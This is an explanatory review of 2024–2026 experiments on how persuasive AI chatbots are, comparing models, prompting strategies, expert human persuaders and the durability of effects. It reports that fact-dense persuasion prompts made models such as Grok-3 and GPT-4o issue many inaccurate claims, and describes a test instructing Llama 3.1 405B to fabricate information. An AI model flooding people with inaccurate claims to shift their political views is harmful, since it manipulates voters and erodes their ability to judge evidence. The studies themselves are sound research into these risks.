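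The two Qwen models in the table above provide a cleaner test, although the paper does not single them out. Both start from the same 72-billion-parameter model, whose size Alibaba has published, so comparing them does not rely on estimates of size. The version with Alibaba's post-training was 2.4 points more persuasive than the version with the researchers' basic post-training, which is more than the fitted line predicts for a tenfold increase in scale. This supports the paper's conclusion, but it is only one pair of models from 2024.

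### Newer models and expert humans

The newest models in the *Science* study date from spring 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, most of them newer, in two experiments with 19,145 people. The topics were the minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments and xAI's Grok 4 was the least, with OpenAI's and Google's models mostly in between. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took its side on the minimum wage by 16.7 percentage points, while Grok 4 raised it by 10.7.

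The companies' ranking by persuasiveness hardly changed when three of them released new models. This is consistent with an effect of each company's training methods, but the companies do not disclose their models' sizes, so scale could also play a part. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. They cite the new models' advantage over campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study found no difference between Claude 3.5 and campaign advertisements. This conclusion is less secure than the ranking because they did not test old and new models in the same experiment.

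Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in text conversations about British policies. Lin was not an author. Participants were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
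|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research, some practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, with the AI to practise against | 9.7 |

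In the experiments with survey participants and debaters, the AI's average effect was 13.9 points, and no individual persuader had a higher estimated effect. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead over the debaters from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but the debaters' own improvement could have been due to chance.

The human persuaders matched the AI only when the researchers restricted it to roughly human speed and length. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The restriction reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, leaving it level with the coached debaters. That drop is larger than the gain the *Science* study predicts from a hundredfold increase in scale, so how much a model is allowed to write can matter as much as how its developers built it. The AI's advantage in speed and length also makes the comparison a limited measure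 of human skill. In addition, the canvassers normally work in spoken conversation, and the platform prevented everyone from pasting in prepared text.

Another experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found sizeable effects on actions such as signing petitions, but these did not necessarily accompany effects on attitudes. A training method that changes people's opinion ratings may therefore have less effect on their behaviour.

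In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants from the experiments with human persuaders, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be due to chance. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of the AI or the canvassers on a new decision to donate.

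## Facts as the means of persuasion, and how accurate they are

AI has an advantage over human persuaders partly because it can put many facts into a conversation very quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that these facts are a key reason AI persuades. They measure information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. The methods that made AI more persuasive mostly raised this number, but often made the claims less accurate.

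### Counting and checking claims

The *Science* study produced too many conversations to check by hand, so the researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the 668,823 messages that the AIs had written in about 91,000 persuasive conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

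To test the AI fact-checking procedure, the researchers gave 198 messages to two professional fact-checkers. The AI's results correlated with the fact-checkers' average ratings at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated less with each other, at 0.78 and 0.67, so even professionals differ on what counts as a claim and how accurate it is. The messages covered the whole range from inaccurate to accurate, but they all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The test therefore doesn't show how well the procedure works on the other models, some of which made many more errors.

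### Eight strategies

In each conversation, the AI received one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The table compares each strategy with a basic prompt that only told the AI to be as persuasive as it could.

| Strategy | Instructions to the AI | Effect relative to basic prompt, all experiments (points) | The same, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
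| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
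| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's core moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Across the experiments, the information prompt had a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy. Human canvassers have used deep canvassing to reduce prejudice, with lasting results, so its failure here may have more to do with AI than with the technique. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may find an AI less empathetic than a person. In GPT-4o's grading of 1,000 of the conversations, the AIs mostly followed their assigned strategies, but no human raters checked those grades.

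Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight strategies to compare, its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be very weak or almost perfect.

The slope of 0.30 does not show the effect of adding one more claim to a conversation. The researchers randomized the strategy, not the number of claims, and changing the strategy changes much more than the number of claims. For example, an AI that follows the deep canvassing instructions spends part of the conversation asking questions. It makes fewer claims but also has less time to argue.

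Some results don't fit the slope of 0.30 points per claim. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was less persuasive. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved people 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved them 15.5. Choosing replies with a reward model added 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations. At 0.30 points each, those claims would add about a third of a point, but the actual gain was 2.32 points.

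Other evidence does support a large role for information. After the conversation, participants rated their agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot". Across strategies, these ratings correlated with persuasion at 0.90 (interval 0.55 to 1.00). This measure doesn't depend on GPT-4o's count of claims, although people may also say they learned a lot because an argument convinced them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all their conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

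### Forbidding facts in Canada and Poland

The election experiments tested the role of facts more directly. The first version of the *Nature* paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, reported only correlations between the AI's strategies and its success, and a referee asked for an experiment. The researchers therefore instructed some of the AIs in Canada and Poland not to use facts or evidence. According to the peer review file, these AIs mostly told stories instead and were significantly less persuasive in both countries.

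That result is for candidate preference, the main outcome. The results for intended votes were less consistent. Lin and colleagues report that the share of Canadians intending to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after conversations with the standard pro-Poilievre AI, but by only 2.5 points when that AI had to avoid facts. For Carney and both Polish candidates, making the AI avoid facts had no significant effect on intended votes.

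In their draft discussion, the authors present the findings as evidence against theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that political loyalties blind people to unwelcome facts. Voters who opposed the AI's candidate moved most, and they moved less when the AI gave no facts. But participants had heard that the AI was neutral, which may have made its facts easier to accept.

A referee questioned what the ban on facts had removed, because the instructions also prohibited "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking" and other reason-based strategies, which the referee called "extremely lobotomizing". The instructions also told the AI to focus on the candidate's qualifications without giving specific facts about them, and the referee found it hard to imagine a meaningful reply. The authors added sample outputs to the supplementary information, which satisfied the referee.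 Readers can use the samples to judge whether the AI still made sense. The experiments show that removing facts and reasoning together weakens persuasion, but the samples can't separate the effects of the two.

Vargiu and Nai raised a different problem in their signed report. The paper presented polite, factual persuasion as a finding about AI, but they asked whether this was "exactly what the LLMs were told to do". In one condition of the Polish experiment, the researchers removed all their advice on how to persuade and told the AI only to win the person over to its candidate. The AI still used much the same strategies, though it told fewer stories, which suggests that these models argue politely and factually by default.

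The AI without detailed instructions was also about as persuasive as the standard AI. It was an estimated 1.8 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. The Bayes factor was 23.8 in favour of no difference, which means that the data were about 24 times as likely if the instructions had no effect as under the alternative tested. However, the interval for the difference runs from 6.3 points less persuasive to 2.7 points more. The standard AI's effect in Poland was about 10 points, so the instructions could still have mattered a good deal.

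### The cost in accuracy

Across the *Science* study, 81% of the AIs' claims were accurate by the researchers' measure, and the average score was 77 out of 100. Accuracy fell when the researchers instructed the AI to give more information. The table shows this for the four models in the third experiment. In each pair, the first number is the average under the other seven prompts and the second is the result under the information prompt.

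| Model | Claims per conversation | Share of claims accurate | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

All four models became more persuasive and less accurate under the information prompt. The share of accurate claims from the March 2025 GPT-4o, the most persuasive model overall, fell from 78% to 62%. More than half of Grok-3's claims under this prompt were inaccurate. A plausible reason is that an AI uses its best-supported facts first and relies on weaker ones as it makes more claims, but the study did not test this.

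Comparisons between experiments are less reliable. Without the researchers' persuasion training, GPT-4.5 was accurate 70% of the time in the second experiment and 81% in the third. Within the second experiment, though, it was clearly less accurate than the much older GPT-3.5, which was accurate 83% of the time.

Whether a more persuasive model is less accurate depends on how developers make it more persuasive. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, with accuracy rising from 40% for the smallest to 74% for the largest. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasion about the same, while the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

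In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive set-ups, the AI made 22.5 claims on average, and 30.0% of them were inaccurate, or about 6.8 per conversation. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about 0.9. The most persuasive set-ups had roughly double the error rate but more than seven times as many inaccurate claims, because the AI also made four times as many claims in total. They also had more accurate claims, about 15.8 compared with 4.7, but a person would have no easy way to tell which claims were accurate.

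### Whether false claims persuade

The fall in accuracy could mean that false claims are especially persuasive, or that they are a side effect of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to test this by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive with this prompt than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance (interval −1.74 to 0.28).

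This was a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, and about 73% of the model's claims were still accurate. Telling this model to make things up did not help it persuade, but the test provides little evidence about how persuasive an AI would be if it lied often and skillfully.

The researchers also tested whether the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate claims predicted persuasion across all their experimental conditions. For a given total, conditions with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion. For an inaccurate claim, the increase was 0.30 points smaller, or almost zero.

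This is only an association, and weaker models probably account for part of it. In the first set of conversations, which included the smallest models, inaccurate claims were associated with much less persuasion. Those models made more errors and were also worse at arguing, so their errors may not be why they were less persuasive.

In their draft discussion of the election experiments, Lin and his co-authors also report no association between accuracy and persuasiveness. The pro-Trump AI was less accurate than the pro-Harris AI and no more persuasive. Conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about personal qualities. Lin and his co-authors acknowledge that they did not randomize accuracy, and they call for experiments that do. On this evidence, false claims look more like a side effect of persuasion than a source of it. If so, a campaign could avoid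 false claims without losing much persuasive power.

### Less accurate arguments for right-leaning candidates

In all three countries, the AIs that argued for the right-leaning candidate (Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki) made less accurate claims than those that argued for the rival. The researchers had instructed both sets of AIs to rely on facts. They measured accuracy with Perplexity, an AI search service, and also had a politically balanced group of people rate claims.

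A referee asked whether the accuracy gap was specific to the models in the American experiment. The researchers had 12 models write opening messages for each candidate and compared their accuracy. Accuracy varied substantially between models, but the pro-Trump messages were consistently less accurate. A flaw in one company's model is therefore an unlikely explanation, although opening messages may not be representative of whole conversations.

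Another referee asked whether a statement such as "Trump is competent" can be true or false. The authors replied with examples. In one, the AI credited Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs with substantial economic growth, which Perplexity rated inaccurate because much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years. In another, the AI praised Harris's unwavering commitment to issues including health care and immigration reform, and Perplexity objected that she had changed her position on several of them. The claim about Harris conflicts with her record, but the one about Trump is more a matter of interpretation, since economists can disagree about how much credit a president deserves.

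Judgements like these could be biased. If Perplexity, or the sources it finds, treats one side's selective arguments more strictly, part of the gap would come from the measurement. The politically balanced human raters help guard against this, and Vargiu and Nai counted them among the study's strengths.

The gap may also come from the text models learn from. If people who argue for right-leaning candidates online make more inaccurate claims, a model that imitates their arguments will repeat the errors. All 12 models would then show the same pattern, because companies train on much of the same public text. The candidates may matter too. Each country had only one right-leaning candidate, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a candidate's politics from the effect of their record or their own inaccurate statements. In Massachusetts, the AIs were accurate on both sides of the psychedelics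 question, so arguing for one side does not by itself make an AI inaccurate.

### Using the same method against false beliefs

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking to an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Lin and his co-authors, who include all three, attribute that effect in their draft discussion to the facts and evidence the AI provided, and describe it as similar in size to the effects in Canada and Poland. Lin has also co-authored a study that uses such dialogues to address scepticism about climate change.
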